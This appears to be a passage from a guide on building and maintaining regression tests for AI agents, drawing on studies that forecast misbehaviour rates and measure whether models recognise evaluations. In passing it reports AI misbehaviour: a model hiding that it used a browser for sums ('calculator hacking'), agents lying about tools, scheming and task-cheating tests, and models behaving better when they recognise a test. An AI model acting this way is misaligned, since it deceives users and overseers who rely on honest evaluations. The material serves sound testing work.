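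The forecast for GPT-5.4 was less impressive when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions before the release but revised them afterwards, when they improved the simulation. They hadn't yet looked at the outcomes, so the test was blind, but it wasn't entirely a forecast made in advance.

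For a team with a regression suite, the audit may be more valuable than the forecasts. GPT-5.1 introduced a fault called calculator hacking, where the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. No existing test covered this. Williams and colleagues say an audit of regenerated replies would have found it before release, but this is one fairly common fault, and they already knew about it when they checked.

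Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on outside data. A language model simulated the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. This simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Without these aids for the simulator, the figure was 11.6%. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions, the simulated rates of misbehaviour also roughly matched the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic for a model already in use, but it doesn't test whether the method can forecast a new model's behaviour.

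Random samples often miss rare failures. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that occurs in 0.003% of them. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A company with a few hundred refund requests a month therefore needs targeted tests for rare, expensive mistakes.

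### Whether models recognise the tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with customers. To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation.

| Source of the run | Classified as an evaluation | Model's reasoning considered how it was being overseen |
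|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replies regenerated from real conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |

This is strong evidence that replies regenerated from real conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests are, at least for this model. The model's judgments seemed to depend largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. That may explain why it always identified SWE-bench runs as tests, even though the tasks come from real bug reports.

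A regression test could lose this advantage during preparation. The reduced refund state has one order, two policies and perhaps a customer with an invented name, so it looks less like a working shop than the original database did. Developers can check whether the difference is noticeable by mixing test runs with real ones and asking a model to classify them. If the model picks out the tests, developers can restore some harmless detail or keep an unreduced version for occasional comparison.

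### How tests age

A test may keep running after it has stopped measuring anything useful. The refund test contains its own copies of the policies, so it can stay valid when the real compensation rate changes. An agent that reads the saved current policy should still request €18. But if developers copy the new rate into the agent's instructions, those instructions will conflict with the saved policy, and a failure may show only that the test is out of date. If they replace the policy search with a tool that can return only the current document, the original mistake is no longer possible.

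Old conversations also become less representative of what users do. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated replies to public chats from 2023 and 2024 to forecast how the same models would behave in recent use. The forecasts were good for ordinary chats, but for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The chats' age explains only part of this gap, because they also contained little agent work. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than they changed between models, although updates to the system's instructions may explain some of that variation.

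If every version passes a regression test, the agent may be handling the case correctly, or the checker may be broken. The developer can find out by putting the fault back, for example by hiding the current policy's date, and confirming that the test fails. This is worth doing before a provider withdraws the old model. To make an easy test harder, the developer can start the agent from a later point in a failed run. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts a model from the beginnings of wrong solutions, choosing some of them so that the model succeeds about half the time. The harder test measures recovery, so its results don't belong on the same graph as the old ones.

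**Agents tuned on the tests.** That method trains the model on the wrong beginnings to help it recover better from early mistakes. If a team trains its agent on saved failures, a higher score on those failures is no longer good evidence of how the agent will handle new ones. Editing the prompt until the suite passes has a similar effect. Jarmak treats a pass as evidence of ability only if it doesn't depend on earlier exposure to the test.

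Huang and colleagues tested how well such lessons transfer by showing agents a past failure and then placing them just before a similar one. Methods that let agents learn from experience generally helped them avoid the second failure, but the agents forgot early lessons as other episodes accumulated, and a lesson from one context could do harm in another. The agents used GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which are no longer current, and the automatic check for a repeated failure was right only 81.8% of the time. It is still sensible to keep some cases that neither the agent nor the people editing its prompt have seen, and to compare pass rates on those cases with pass rates on the others.

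A test suite built from past failures covers the old version's mistakes but not new ones, so a new agent could pass every test and be worse overall. Choosing tasks because they failed can also make an unchanged agent appear to improve. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and has a 5% chance of failing each one. About 50 runs fail, and the team turns them into tests. If it reruns the same agent once on each test, about 47 will pass. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the team can run the old version several times on each task before accepting it as a test. The team also needs to review a random sample of recent runs regularly to find new kinds of failure.

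### When to re-record, rewrite or retire a test

| What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| A tool returns its results in a new format, but the failure is still possible | Re-record the state with the new tool |
| New versions rarely take the steps in the saved prefix | Re-record from a recent run, or start the test earlier |
| The right answer has changed, or the checker rejects good runs | Rewrite the checker |
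| The team has tuned the agent on this case | Write new cases with the same trigger, and keep some of them hidden |
| Every version passes, and the test still catches the fault when a developer puts it back | Keep the test, but run it less often |
| The failure is no longer possible, or another test covers it | Retire the test |

A new model's failure is not by itself a reason to re-record the prefix. A team that replaces the prefix every time a new version fails may gradually remove from the tests the situations that the agent handles badly. The developer should first read the failed runs and check whether real users could still put the agent in that situation.

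After rewriting or re-recording a test, the developer should run the old and new tests on the same version of the agent. If the pass rate goes from 95% to 80%, the test has become harder, and the team can record the change. Without this comparison, someone reviewing the results later could blame the drop on a new model adopted around the same time.
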